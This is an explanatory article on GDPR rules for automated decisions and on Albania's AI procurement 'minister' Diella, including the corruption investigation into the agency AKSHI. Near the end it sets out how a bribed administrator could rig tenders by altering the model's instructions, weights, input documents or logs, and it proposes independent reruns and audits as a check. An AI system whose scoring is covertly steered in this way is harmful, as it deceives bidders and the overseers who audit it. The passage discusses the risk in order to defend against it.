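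Data protection law's rules on automated decisions protect people, not companies. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person has the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then generally demand human intervention and contest the result. The regulation defines personal data as information about an identifiable human being, which excludes information about a company as a separate legal person.

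Suppose software rejects two window cleaners' bids for the same contract. One is a sole trader, so the decision is about a person, who can argue that Article 22 applies. The other bids through a limited company of which she is the only owner and employee, so the rejected bidder is the company. Her personal details in the bid are still protected, but that does not normally give the company a right to have a person reconsider its rejection.

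A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person confirms the model's score. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A sole trader could try the same argument against a buyer whose staff nearly always follow the model.

National law can close the gap for companies. Under Article 30 of Italy's 2023 procurement code, every firm has a right to know whether an automated process is making decisions about it and to receive meaningful information about the logic used. A person must also be able to check the automated decision and overrule it. It is unclear whether Italy could keep all of these rules if a directly applicable EU regulation replaced the directives.

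### Albania's AI minister

As a candidate for EU membership, Albania must bring its procurement law into line with the EU's. Corruption in public tenders has been one of the obstacles to membership. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the government's online portal. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) dates its launch to January 2025.

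In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the AI system Diella as a member of his cabinet. He said it would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The article added that the government had given no details of human oversight.

Diella's legal basis was thin. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that President Bajram Begaj provided for Diella in the decree that appointed Rama prime minister. Parliament approved the government on 18 September. But El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that nobody ever named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The opposition Democratic Party has taken this question to the Constitutional Court.

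There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a tender, so the question has had no practical effect so far. A year after the appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that the technical specifications were barely finished. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW that nobody knew whether Diella had been trained as an independent system. On the portal, it was still an avatar giving simple answers.

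The government has meanwhile changed its promise. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, sets a target of introducing AI into procurement by the following autumn, probably that of 2027. In November 2026 the government presented a new system of centralised purchasing. Technology is to support every step while people make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella's visible role was to introduce the system in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

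Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on a range of tenders alongside Diella. He expects losing bidders to want to check every page at first, and Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports his promise that they will be able to audit the process manually. If he keeps that promise, bidders will be much better protected than under the original plan, because they will at least be able to see what they are appealing against.

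### Would software resist bribery?

Rama argues that Diella is immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. An LLM has no use for money and no relatives to favour or protect. It could also apply the same instructions to every bid and keep a full log, which a corrupt evaluator would avoid doing. These are real advantages in scoring bids.

Albanian prosecutors now allege corruption, much of it before or after that moment. They are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. They accuse senior officials of taking bribes to rig tenders worth tens of millions of euros for a criminal group. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, has been charged and placed under house arrest, and the authorities have frozen more than €40 million in assets. The charges have not been proved, and El País found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself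 for wrongdoing.

Tirana Times reports that prosecutors accuse the suspects of using threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw appeals over AKSHI's tenders, and accuse businessmen of taking part in tenders only for show. An incorruptible scorer would not have prevented either practice. If the other bids are designed to lose, even an honest scorer will pick the winner that the group has arranged. A right of appeal also doesn't protect companies that are too frightened to use it. Fear keeps some of Amazon's suppliers silent too, though the intimidation alleged in Albania is more violent.

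Critics also ask who controls the software. Someone who wants a certain firm to win could bribe the person who writes the model's instructions, sets the weights or decides which documents it reads. The Albanian Mechanism's *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate* quotes a former deputy prime minister, Arben Ahmetaj, calling AKSHI "Rama's private playground". His jibe is not evidence of interference, but the agency does hold both the system and its data. A bribed administrator could influence every tender the system scores, whereas a bribed evaluator affects only the tenders they work on.

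The manual audit that Rama promises could expose such interference if the auditors do not depend on AKSHI for their evidence, since a person able to change the model's instructions may also be able to change the agency's logs. An independent body could receive copies of the bids when they arrive, and of the model and its instructions before scoring begins, then rerun the scoring and compare the results.
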